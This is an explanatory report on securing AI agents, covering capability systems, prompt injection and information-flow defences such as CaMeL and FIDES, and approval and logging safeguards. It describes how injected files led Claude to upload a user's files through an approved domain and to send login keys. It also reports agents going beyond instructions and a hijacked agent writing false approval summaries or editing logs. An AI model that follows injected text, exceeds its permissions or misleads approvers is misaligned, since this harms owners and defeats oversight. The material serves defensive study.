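Not every version of seL4 has all six proofs. Heiser notes that the proofs apply only when the kernel runs on a single processor core, although work on a multicore version is under way. The Foundation's *seL4 News* reports that the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors is now complete.

The proofs also rest on assumptions, which the Foundation sets out in *What the Proofs Assume*. On Arm, about 340 lines of assembly code and about 1,200 lines of start-up code must be correct. The hardware must work as described and be free of tampering. Devices that access memory directly, such as a laptop's network card and disk, must be absent or behave properly. Hardware can restrict such devices, but the Foundation's *Verified Configurations* states that none of the verified versions takes that hardware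 into account. The confidentiality proof does not cover information that leaks through timing.

Within these limits, the verified code has a good record. The Foundation reports no functional defects in it since the first proof was finished in 2009, but has found small defects in every kind of kernel code that the proofs don't cover. Release 17.0.0 fixed more problems, some reported by Anthropic, in unverified versions and in code outside the proofs.

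The proofs cannot show that a developer has granted the right capabilities. Integrity, for instance, holds only if the developer has not given two isolated programs write access to each other. seL4 is also hard to use on a personal computer, because it has no file system, network software or device drivers of its own. Heiser calls it "the assembly language of OSes". It is mainly used in products with a fixed purpose, such as electric cars from the Chinese manufacturer NIO. An owner could run Linux in a virtual machine on seL4, which would isolate it from other virtual machines, but an agent inside it would still have the ambient authority of its Linux account.

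### Capsicum, WebAssembly and AgenticOS

Capsicum adds capabilities to an existing operating system and has been part of FreeBSD since version 9.0. A program starts normally, opens the files and connections it needs, and then enters capability mode. From then on, it cannot open anything by its global name and can use only the descriptors it already holds or receives from other programs. Each descriptor can carry limits, such as read-only access. The owner has to trust the whole FreeBSD kernel, which has no proof comparable to seL4's.

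WebAssembly is a portable format for compiled programs. A WebAssembly program can use its own memory, but to reach anything else it has to call functions that the host supplies. The WebAssembly System Interface, or WASI, standardises many of these functions. The host can open one folder and pass the program a handle to it, and the program can then open files only inside that folder. This makes WebAssembly a good fit for small agent tools, such as a program that reads invoices. The restriction depends on the software that runs the program and on which functions the host supplies. If the host supplies a function that runs any shell command, the program gains the host's ambient authority.

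*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an operating system that applies capabilities to an agent's whole task. Before the agent starts, the system receives a manifest listing the documents, network destinations, tools and outputs that the task requires. It then builds an interface with only the operations the manifest covers. If the manifest does not mention the network, the agent's environment contains no function for using the network. General operations, such as opening any file or starting any program, are never available.

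Each request in AgenticOS carries a token tied to the agent, the manifest, the chain of requests and a budget, so the agent cannot reuse it for another task. Network permissions specify the domain, the part of the site, the type of request, the type of data and the budget. A separate gateway keeps all passwords and keys and carries out approved requests on the agent's behalf. Zhao and colleagues describe a concept and report no working system or test results. Their security argument also depends on the isolation layer, the policy software and the manifest being trustworthy.

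### How files left Cowork through an approved domain

Anthropic learned from an outside report that permission to contact one website can be much broader than it looks. Cowork's virtual machine could connect only to domains on an approved list, which included the domain of Anthropic's API because Cowork cannot work without it.

The attack began with a malicious file in the folder that the user had shared with Cowork. The file contained hidden instructions and an API key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and used the attacker's key to upload them through the API. The network proxy let the request through because its destination was on the approved list, so the files reached the attacker's account even though the sandbox had enforced its rules correctly.

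Anthropic had thought of the list as a filter on destinations. It now suggests treating each entry as a capability grant, because approving a domain gives the agent access to every function available there. In this case, the entry let the agent upload files to any Anthropic account.

The attacker's key was a capability in text form, so it could enter Cowork inside an ordinary document. It would not have appeared in a review of the credentials that Anthropic had issued to the agent. Anthropic fixed this by adding a second proxy inside the virtual machine, which passes requests to the API only if they carry that machine's session token. The proxy also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch content from elsewhere. It has to run inside the virtual machine because the servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from those of other customers. The session token carries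 fewer rights than the user's login and can be revoked without affecting that login.

### Combinations, vague requests and old software

Several permitted actions can add up to a harmful one. If the assistant may read a contract and reply to an email, a hijacked assistant can put the contract in the reply. Zhao and colleagues give a similar example of an agent that fetches data, summarises it, writes the summary to a document and uploads the document, passing a separate check at each step. They propose tracking where data came from and restricting where it may go. The data labels in CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection, serve the same purpose.

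Narrow grants are also hard to derive from vague requests. "Pay this invoice" identifies a file, a payee and an amount, but "sort out my trip to Lisbon" does not specify which calendar to read, which airlines to contact, how much to spend or whom to tell. A generous grant brings back much of the ambient authority that capabilities are meant to remove, while a narrow one forces the agent to keep stopping to ask for more. Letting the agent write its own manifest is risky if it has already read an attacker's email.

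Zhao and colleagues accept that no analysis can determine the intent of an arbitrary program. They suggest observing agents during development to help draft manifests, and asking a person to confirm high-risk actions. Sometimes the owner's action can itself grant permission. For example, dragging an invoice into the assistant's window identifies the file and can also give the assistant permission to read it.

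Existing desktop software is a further obstacle. Miller and Shapiro give the example of Solitaire, which needs a window, the player's input and perhaps one file for saved games, but which mainstream systems of the time ran with all of the user's authority. Many programs rely on such access to find their settings, fonts and add-ons by name. AgenticOS removes the system calls they use, so they cannot run inside it without changes. If the owner runs a spreadsheet program outside the restricted environment and lets the agent send it file names, the program can become a confused deputy. Hardy warned in 1988 that adding capabilities to older mechanisms sometimes did more harm than good, because the resulting systems had the disadvantages of both.

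### Why capabilities protect only the owner

An owner with root can create any capability, because root can change the kernel's records of who holds which capability. Using seL4 would not prevent this on a machine whose owner chooses what it boots, since the owner could supply a modified kernel or a first process that keeps access to all the memory it hands out. Hardy's later system, KeyKOS, used capabilities to let users who distrusted each other share one computer, but this works only if none of them controls the kernel.

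## Prompt injection and control of information flow

Narrow capabilities limit the damage a hijacked agent can do, but they do not prevent hijacking. An attacker can hijack an agent because its model receives the owner's request and a stranger's email in the same form.

### One stream of text

When the owner asks the mail assistant for a summary of the morning's mail, the runtime builds a list of messages and gives each one a role that marks it as the provider's instructions, the owner's request, or a tool result. The emails are in the tool results. The runtime then joins the list into a single string, which the model rereads at every step (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*).

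Markers in the string show where each message begins. Training makes a model more likely to follow text marked as the owner's and to treat text marked as a tool result only as information, but it does not guarantee either behavior. An operating system's kernel, by contrast, receives a program's requests as system calls and never treats the contents of a file as commands.

Written rules do not create a boundary either. The agents that Pirch and colleagues tested keep their security guidance in text files that the model reads along with everything else, so later text can override it. Microsoft points out that a digital signature can prove where a document came from, but not that a model can safely read it.

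### Fetched content, stored memory and a deceived owner

Indirect prompt injection, the most often discussed form, arrives in content the agent fetches, such as an email, a web page or a shared document. It scales well because one email sent to a thousand inboxes can reach every agent that summarises them. Vetting the agent's tools does not prevent it. In Anthropic's example, a GitHub connector passes malware checks and still loads a project description containing an attacker's instructions. If the attack works, the log records only a successful, authorised request.

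Stored memory lets an injection outlast the session it arrived in. Suppose a hidden instruction in an email makes the mail assistant save a note that the owner wants a copy of every invoice sent to a certain address. Even if the owner deletes the email, the runtime loads the note again the next morning. In the design that Pirch and colleagues describe, long-term memory goes into the system prompt, the part of the input that holds the agent's standing instructions. A stranger's text can therefore return as one of those instructions, with no sign of its origin. Anthropic warns that project instruction files, shared folders and the saved state of scheduled agents can carry injections in the same way.

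An attacker can also persuade the owner to paste in malicious instructions. Anthropic tested this on its own staff in February 2026. A researcher emailed an employee asking for help and included a prompt to run in Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine work, but one of its steps was to send the employee's cloud login keys to an outside server. The employee ran it. Over 25 runs of the same prompt, Claude sent the keys 24 times.

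Claude's trained defences and Anthropic's filters look for text that conflicts with what the user wants, but here the user had supplied the text. Anthropic comments that a human contractor with the same script would have done the same. A file rule that stopped Claude from reading the keys, or a network rule that blocked the upload, would have prevented the theft, because neither depends on judging anyone's intent. By default, Claude Code's sandbox provides only the network rule.

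After the exercise, staff shared the working prompt on the company's internal Slack, and someone noticed that some internal agents read Slack. Those agents could now fetch the prompt, so the staff added a marker string to the thread to reveal whether any agent had picked it up.

### How often attacks succeed

Researchers measure resistance by the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wants. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, Anthropic reports a rate of about 0.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 on a single attempt, and 5 to 6% after 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker can learn from earlier failures. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 would be:

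1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

The measured rate is lower, even though learning from failure should help the attacker. This may be because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If attacks succeeded 1.4% of the time in 7% of the test scenarios and never in the rest, the average success rate would still be about 0.1% for one attempt, but 5.3% after 100 attempts. Rounding could also explain the gap, since a true rate of 0.055% per attempt would give 5.4% after 100 independent attempts.

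The unevenness is clearer in figures for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been about 38% within ten attempts and 99% within 100.

Even a 0.1% success rate matters when an attacker has many targets. Someone who sent one such email to 1,000 owners could expect about one success.

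Anthropic's September 2026 system card, or test report, for Claude Fable 5.1 has newer figures from another Gray Swan benchmark, with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks that had worked well across different models. The table gives the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
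| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest model from another company | not given | not given | 9.2% |
| Most other frontier models | not given | not given | 24–53% |

Most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 came in tasks where it operated a graphical screen. The attack success rate after 15 attempts was 4.1% in those tasks, 0.3% in coding, and 0.0% in tasks that used tools, the category closest to the mail assistant. In 23% of runs, a safety classifier passed the task to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, but this made little difference to the success rate.

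These were all known attacks, and a model can resist them but still be vulnerable to new ones. Gray Swan therefore also used earlier Claude models to train an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios, then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against the newer models. The table shows the results for models with extended reasoning on. The "probes" are detectors that inspect tool results before the model acts on them.

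| Model | Successful attempts, no probes | Scenarios broken, no probes | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios broken, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 had the best score against the known attacks but the worst of these three against the trained attacker. Anthropic calls the trained-attacker test deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually do not know the details of the target system, and repeated attempts increase the risk of detection.

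*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's own figure, which implies that about 2.9% of indirect attacks on the model succeeded. OpenAI used a different test, so this figure can't be used to rank GPT-6 Sol against Claude. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security vendor PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on frontier models from every provider.

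### Models an owner can download

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, can resist prompt injection better than some closed models. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*, a table of benchmark results from May 2026, lists attack success rates of 16.6% for Kimi K2.5 and 27.8% for GLM-5, both open-weight. The closed models in the table range from 10.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 29.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

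Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5, however, are far too large for an ordinary home computer, and their rates are a poor guide to models that would fit on one. It is much less certain how well home-size models resist attacks. A low attack success rate could be misleading, because a model that often fails at its owner's tasks will probably often fail at an attacker's too. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small closed model. Only 2.1% of attacks on it succeeded, but it also completed only 28% of its ordinary tasks.

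### CaMeL: a plan the email cannot change

Developers can filter a model's input, mark untrusted text so that the model can identify its source, or train the model to ignore injected instructions. All three defences depend on learned behaviour. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) argues that such defences cannot give strong guarantees, because a determined and patient attacker can always find a way past them.

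Debenedetti and colleagues, who proposed CaMeL in 2025, assumed that a model may obey whatever it reads. Their design therefore keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. It builds on the programmer Simon Willison's earlier suggestion to divide an agent between a model with tools and a model without them.

Suppose the owner tells the mail assistant, "Find the restaurant's email about Friday and send the address to Marta." With CaMeL, the request goes through five steps:

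1. A planning model receives the request and descriptions of the tools, but no mail. It writes a short program that finds the email, extracts the address, looks up Marta's contact details and sends her a message.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the restaurant's email in a variable, a named slot whose contents the planning model never sees.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the address. The interpreter stores this in another variable.
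4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with the people who may read it. Any value computed from others inherits their restrictions, so the address still counts as untrusted.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. The policy might require that the recipient come from the owner's request or contacts, and that the recipient have permission to read the content.

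If the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the owner's contracts, the second model may follow it, but that model can only return text. The program has no step that opens a contract, and the email cannot add one. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this control-flow integrity, meaning only trusted information determines which actions the agent can take and in what order.

A fixed program still needs the policy check. If the owner asks the assistant to send a contract to the address given in a lawyer's email, a forged email can supply the attacker's address without changing the program. A policy that limits who may read the contract would block the message.

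The phishing exercise would defeat the first part of this design, because the planning model treats whatever the owner submits as trusted, so it would write the theft into the program. Only a policy on where login keys may be sent could then stop the theft, the same kind of limit Anthropic recommended.

### Results and cost in completed tasks

AgentDojo is a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in office work, banking, messaging and travel, and 35 attacker goals. Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted it to teams in which one agent delegates work to specialised agents, and ran 949 attacks on each model in each configuration. They used CaMeL without policies, so the results measure only the effect of separating the plan from the data.

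| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the benchmark without help, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating it as immune. The attacks may be too weak, and adaptive attackers have broken every frontier model in a large competition.

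On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models. The loss averaged 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, which implies an average of about 27 points for the other three.

Part of the difficulty is that CaMeL's planning model has to write code to process a tool's output before seeing any of it, whereas an ordinary agent can look at the output and adapt. The researchers had to add a full description of each tool's output format before CaMeL worked reasonably well.

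Other tasks are impossible for any model to plan in advance. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if the same sequence of actions would be correct whatever the data contained. Sending Marta the restaurant's address is nearly data-independent. "Complete the tasks due today in my to-do app" is not, because the list determines which tools the agent needs. An agent that follows the list must let it partly decide which actions to take, so an attacker who can add an item can influence those actions.

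### FIDES and labels on everything

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the agent revise its plan as it works. FIDES labels every message and tool result for integrity and confidentiality.

The integrity label is either "trusted" or "untrusted", and anything that draws on untrusted data becomes untrusted. The confidentiality label is the set of people who may read the data. When the agent combines two sources, only people who may read both may read the result:

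{Ana, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ben, Carla, Dev} = {Ben, Carla}

Nobody can reliably tell which parts of the input a model used, so FIDES gives each reply the combined label of everything the model read. A single email from a stranger would make the entire conversation untrusted and block most later actions. To avoid this, FIDES puts the email in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. It does this only when the content would change the conversation's label, so the model can still read trusted results directly.

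The agent may then take a consequential action, such as making a payment, only if untrusted data did not influence the decision. It may send data only if every recipient has permission to read it.

The planning model can send a question about a hidden email to a separate model that has no tools, and can restrict the form of the answer. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, too little to hold an attacker's instructions, so the owner's policy might allow the agent to act on it. A free-text answer would remain untrusted.

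With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo and completed more tasks than a basic agent using the same model: 8% more with GPT-4o and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. Without policy checks, practical attacks worked against every design tested, including FIDES. This differs from CaMeL's results without policies because the planning model in FIDES can open a variable and read the attacker's text.

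Labels could also help against memory poisoning. In FIDES, data that a tool writes to storage takes the label of whatever influenced the write. If the mail assistant's runtime kept that label with the saved note about invoices, the note would still be labelled untrusted when the assistant read it the next morning, and it could not be used to authorise an email.

### When labels get lost between agents

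Peters-Gill and colleagues found that several agents can each run CaMeL correctly and still be insecure as a group. In their demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. One agent read the applicant database, where the researchers had planted an instruction. A second agent wrote the summary and a third sent it.

The first two agents carried out their plans unchanged, but the second included the summary in its message to the third, whose planning model treated the whole message as a trusted request. The third agent sent the summary to Julie and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, and it accounted for every attack that succeeded against CaMeL in their benchmark. An assistant that writes notes for its own later sessions faces the same danger, because a later session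 may treat the notes as trusted.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction, which may not depend on any tool's output, and variables, which hold all data that does, along with its labels. The receiving agent's planning model cannot read the variables. No attack in the benchmark succeeded against this version. On AssetOpsBench, it lowered the share of tasks completed by another 3.2 percentage points on average, but by less than one point with the two strongest models.

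The interpreter is another possible weak point. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that even CaMeL's restricted Python has features that make it hard to guarantee where information flows. The paper recommends a purpose-built language with simple conditions and loops that always end.

### Noninterference and what still leaks

These systems approximate a property called noninterference. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which develops a formal language for agent programs, expresses it in terms of ordered labels: only inputs with the same label or a lower one may influence a result. For secrets, this means that if two runs differ only in their secret data, an outsider should see the same thing both times. In symbols:

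if d₁ =ₗ d₂, then run(d₁) =ₗ run(d₂)

Here d₁ and d₂ are two versions of the data, and =ₗ means they look the same to someone who can see only the public parts. In the integrity version, text from strangers takes the place of secret data, so two runs that differ only in that text should lead to the same trusted decisions.

Language models can give different answers to the same input, so *The LLMbda Calculus* compares the probabilities of results instead of single results. Its version of the property is "termination-insensitive", so it does not cover what an outsider could learn from whether a run finishes.

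Costa and colleagues chose a weaker property for FIDES, called explicit secrecy, because full noninterference would rule out too much useful work. Under noninterference, an agent that had read anything secret could do almost nothing that an outsider might see. Explicit secrecy considers each path through the agent's actions separately and requires that no secret data flow into public outputs along that path. It does not cover what an outsider can learn from which path the agent took.

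Suppose the owner tells the assistant to read a medical letter and cancel Friday's dinner if the result is bad. The message to the restaurant contains nothing from the letter, but someone at the restaurant who knew about the instruction could infer the result from the cancellation. Message timing and network packet sizes can also reveal information, and explicit secrecy does not cover either.

Untrusted data can also influence which path a program takes. If CaMeL's program contains one action for a cheap flight and another for an expensive one, a false price in an email can determine which action runs. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. They do not count it as a breach of control-flow integrity, because both actions were already in the program, but the owner could still end up with the wrong flight.

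A policy that accepts one bit at a time also needs to limit the number of questions, because twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish more than a million possibilities. Labels also can't correct false statements. If the restaurant's email gives the wrong address, CaMeL will still send that address to Marta.

### When the model runs on the owner's machine

A model on the owner's laptop does not come with the provider's filters. In the coding test, Anthropic's probes cut the share of attempts that succeeded against Fable 5.1 from 9.26% to 2.05%. The owner of a local model can install a detector, but must maintain it without seeing the attacks that a large provider sees across its customers.

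If the mail assistant uses a public model, the attacker also benefits, because anyone can download the same weights and test attacks in private, where no provider can see the failures or close the attacker's account. If each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success, the attacker has an even chance of finding an email that works within 693 tries. The attacker might then send the owner only that email, so the single-attempt success rates in system cards are a poor measure of the risk.

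An attack that works in a private test may still fail on the owner's machine, because the attacker may not know the owner's instructions, memory or other mail, and the model's answers may vary. But many owners keep a popular agent's default settings, which an attacker can copy. The conditions of Gray Swan's coding test, with many attempts and knowledge of the target, are therefore more realistic for a local model than for one on a provider's servers. An owner who wants to get round the model's refusals can also retry without limit.

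CaMeL and FIDES do not depend on keeping the weights secret or on limiting the number of attempts. Their interpreters and policy checks are ordinary programs that can run offline. Microsoft likewise recommends that, in disconnected systems, the model recommends an action and a fixed set of rules outside the model determines whether it is allowed. Like sandboxes and capabilities, these checks protect only the owner.

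The planning model is the main obstacle to running CaMeL on a laptop. CaMeL tends to reduce the number of completed tasks more with weaker models, and a model that fits on a laptop is likely to be weaker than the best ones in the tests. An owner could use a strong remote model for planning and a small local one for reading, since CaMeL's planning model needs only the request and the tool descriptions. The mail would then stay on the laptop, but the provider would see every request, and the assistant would stop working when the connection failed.

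## How an owner checks and approves what an agent does

Access rules cannot cover every case in advance, so many agents stop and ask their owner before taking a risky action. How well the owner can judge the action depends on information that often comes from the agent.

### Approval prompts and fatigue

Anthropic reported in May 2026 that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. But the same users rejected 39% of Claude's plans, which suggests they read plans more closely than single commands. Sixty-two percent had also turned prompts off, either by bypassing permissions or by clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands.

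Anthropic then hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study that measured attention directly. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 13.6% refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. None of the testers' own files were at risk, so owners may be more careful on their own machines. But low stakes don't explain the decline, because they were just as low at the start of a session.

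Experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. Interrupting depends on noticing when the agent goes off track, which Anthropic expects to become harder as agents write more ambitious commands.

### Approval by a classifier

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a classifier model that judges each action before it runs. It became the default on Anthropic's individual and team plans in August 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results, so the agent cannot argue for its action to the classifier, and instructions hidden in a web page do not reach the classifier directly.

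| Test of the classifier | Result |
|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic staff's sessions | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| 52 real cases in which Claude went beyond its instructions | Missed 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Missed 5.7% |
| The dangerous commands from the study of testers | Missed 11% |
| Synthetic attacks by the safety company Apollo Research | Missed 7%, down from 12% before Anthropic strengthened it |

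In most of the 17% that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

Auto mode is less reliable when requests are unclear. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an independent test with 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, in which auto mode missed 81% of risky actions. Many of the missed actions were file edits inside the project, which the classifier doesn't check. The test used an early version of auto mode, so the figure may be out of date.

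The classifier's results stayed level however long a session lasted. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. Like Anthropic's other filters, the classifier is not available to the all-local mail assistant.

### When the agent writes the question

Reading an approval prompt carefully does not help if the prompt is false. In many coding agents, the agent itself writes the summary that the user approves. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) describes how a hijacked agent can exploit this by summarising a harmful command as harmless, pushing the dangerous part out of view with filler, encoding the command to disguise it, or running a different command after the user agrees. Companies that received a report of these attacks classed them as outside their threat models.

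Weng sets four conditions for a trustworthy approval:

- A program outside the agent describes the action, working from the action itself.
- The description includes every fact that matters for security, such as where data will go.
- The description and the answer travel over a channel that the agent can neither draw on nor answer.
- Only the approved action can run.

The second condition is hard to meet for shell commands, because a program cannot always determine what a command will do. Weng's prototype marks such commands "uninspectable" and prompts the user. It let through 10.0% of 1,330 known abuses of ordinary Unix programs without a prompt, and marked 87.0% of 28,798 normal commands uninspectable. An owner who saw a prompt for most commands would soon go back to approving commands by habit. Adding programs to the prototype's trusted list would reduce the prompts but let more abuses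 through.

### A display and a button the agent cannot reach

Weng's third condition is an old idea called a trusted path. TLDP's *Set up a Trusted Path* gives the traditional example of the attack it is meant to prevent, in which a program imitates a computer's login screen and records the next password someone types. NIST's definition requires a mechanism that only the user or the system's security functions can activate and that untrusted software cannot imitate.

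An agent that can draw on the screen and control the mouse and keyboard can imitate an approval dialog or click "Approve" on a real one. Moving the approval request to a chat application does not help if the agent can also write in the chat.

An operating system can reserve a dialog and a key combination that ordinary programs cannot imitate. This works against an agent with an ordinary account, but an agent with root can change the operating system. A separate device with its own screen, button and signing key works even against an agent with root, provided the agent does not control the device.

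### Confirming the plumber's payment

Suppose hidden instructions in the plumber's €240 invoice have hijacked the mail assistant and told it to send €5,000 elsewhere. The owner confirms payments on a phone or a hardware wallet, a small device that keeps a signing key and has its own screen. The phone or wallet has to sign all the data in this table.

| Data | Must the owner see it? | What an attacker could do if the signature did not cover it |
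|---|---|---|
| Recipient's account number | Yes | Send the money to another account under the plumber's name |
| Amount and currency | Yes | Change €240 to €5,000 |
| Account that pays | Yes | Take the money from the owner's savings |
| A payment number that works once | No | Submit the same approval again |
| Expiry time | Preferably | Keep the approval and use it months later |

The payment then takes four steps:

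1. The laptop sends the data to the device as separate fields, without any description by the agent.
2. The device shows the fields on its own screen. The owner compares the account number with a source outside the laptop, such as an old paper invoice.
3. The owner presses the button, and the device signs a digest, a short value computed from all the fields:

   signature = Sign(key, H(payer, recipient, amount, currency, number, expiry))

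4. The bank computes the digest from the payment order it received, checks the signature and the payment number, and pays.

If the attacker changes the amount after the owner has approved it, the digest no longer matches and the bank rejects the order. If the attacker changes it earlier, the device's screen shows the changed amount, €5,000. Claessens and colleagues describe SET, an earlier card payment system that also used a signature to tie each payment to its amount, whereas an ordinary card number works for any amount.

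The protection depends on which computer checks the signature. An attacker with root on the laptop cannot alter the bank's check. But if the owner uses the device to approve deleting a folder, the program that checks the signature runs on the laptop, and an attacker with root can bypass the check.

The device also has to display the same data that it signs. In *I-HITL* (2026), a method for proving that a human approved an agent's action, the agent writes the description shown in the phone app, and the proof does not cover that description. *I-HITL* identifies the lack of a trusted display as its biggest gap.

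*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tests a system close to the one above. A gateway works out the effect of each tool call and builds the approval card from that effect. It carries out only the stored action, and only after a passkey on the user's phone has signed the action's digest. In these experiments, the phone gave no measurable benefit over a trusted confirmation on the computer. The comparison is demanding because it assumes the computer's confirmation can be trusted, which is no longer true once an attacker has root.

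Even with a second screen, flooding a simulated human approver with requests worked 45 to 60% of the time. A second screen therefore does little about fatigue, and owners should reserve it for the few actions they could not undo.

### Checking that the laptop is unaltered

Someone alone with a laptop for a few minutes can replace its start-up software with a version that records the disk password. Security researcher Joanna Rutkowska named this the evil maid attack in 2009, with a hotel maid as the example attacker. An agent with root access can change some of the same software without physical access to the machine.

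With verified boot, each stage of the start-up software checks a signature on the next stage and stops if the check fails. Whoever holds the signing key decides what may run. According to the threat model of Heads, an open-source firmware replacement, one mode of Intel's Boot Guard permanently fixes the manufacturer's key in the chipset, so the owner cannot install other firmware.

Google's Pixel phones let owners add their own key. Android's *Device state* says that setting the key should require physical confirmation, so that software alone cannot do it, and that the phone should announce at every start that it is running a custom system. The phone should also keep accepting systems signed with the built-in key, so an owner who adds a key still has to trust the manufacturer.

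Measured boot records what starts and does not block anything. The record is in the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip, whose registers reset when the computer powers off. Before each stage starts the next, it sends the TPM a digest of that next stage, and the TPM updates a register:

new value = H(old value ‖ digest of the next stage)

Here ‖ means the TPM joins the two values before computing H. Software can add to a register but cannot set it to a chosen value, so a changed component produces a different final value.

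Rutkowska's *Anti Evil Maid* (2011) uses these registers to let owners check that their computer's startup software hasn't been altered. The owner chooses a secret phrase or photo, which the TPM encrypts so that it can be decrypted only when the registers hold the expected values. At each start, the owner waits for the secret to appear before typing the disk password. No warning appears when the check fails, because altered software could leave it out.

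A fixed phrase is useless once an attacker has seen it, since altered software can display it too. *Anti Evil Maid 2 Turbo Edition* (Garrett, 2015) replaces the phrase with a number that the laptop and the owner's phone both compute from a shared secret and the time. The owner checks that they match. An attacker who copies one number can't use it later, because the number changes with time.

These checks have practical limits:

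- An update to the kernel or firmware changes the measurements. With Qubes OS's *qubes-antievilmaid*, the owner then has to type the disk password without seeing the secret, so an attack at the same moment could pass for an update.
- The Qubes OS version does not work with UEFI, the start-up system of current PCs. 3mdeb's *TrenchBoot Anti Evil Maid* (2024), a newer version, did not support it either in April 2024.
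- On seven of the 24 entries in Heads' list of supported boards, software with access to the operating system can reset the TPM and forge the measurements. An agent with root could therefore defeat the check on those machines.
- The measurements cover start-up software. If an attacker has planted a false note in the mail assistant's memory, the laptop will still show the right number.

### The cuckoo attack

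An owner who has not set up a shared secret can ask the TPM for a signed report of its registers and check the signature with a phone. *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform* (Parno, 2008) shows how malware can defeat this check with a "cuckoo attack". The TPM's certificate proves that a genuine TPM signed the report, but not that the TPM is inside the owner's laptop. Malware on the laptop can therefore forward the phone's request to a clean computer in the attacker's possession, whose TPM returns a report that passes the phone's check.

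Disconnecting the laptop does not solve the problem. The attacker physically holds the other TPM, so they can extract its private key and build it into the malware, which then needs no connection. Timing the reply does not help either, because light could circle the earth about four times while an average TPM produced a signature.

According to Parno, the attack works because the owner accepts the computer's own report of which TPM it contains. The owner needs to get that information from another source. Parno considers a special port wired directly to the TPM the most secure solution, but finds it more practical to print a digest of the TPM's public key on the case for the owner to enter into a checking device. Both solutions assume that the checking device is trustworthy and that nobody has tampered with the laptop's hardware.

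Garrett's method avoids the basic cuckoo attack because another TPM does not have the shared secret. But a thief can swap the laptop for a lookalike that relays the correct number from the stolen one, then sends back the password the owner types. The Heads project recommends putting glitter nail polish on the case screws. The owner photographs the pattern and later checks that it has not changed, so a lookalike would have to reproduce the pattern too.

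### Logs the agent cannot rewrite

An owner who did not watch the agent can read its log afterwards. But an agent running under the owner's account can edit any log the owner can edit. Claude Code's auto mode has a rule against disabling logs, which works only if the classifier detects the attempt.

One way to reveal changes is to link the entries, so that each digest depends on all the entries before it:

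digestₙ = H(digestₙ₋₁ ‖ entryₙ)

Changing one old entry changes every later digest, but an attacker who can rewrite the whole file can recompute all the digests, or delete the last few entries and leave a shorter chain that looks correct. Claessens and colleagues list resistance to changes, insertions and truncation as separate requirements for the records a mobile agent collects.

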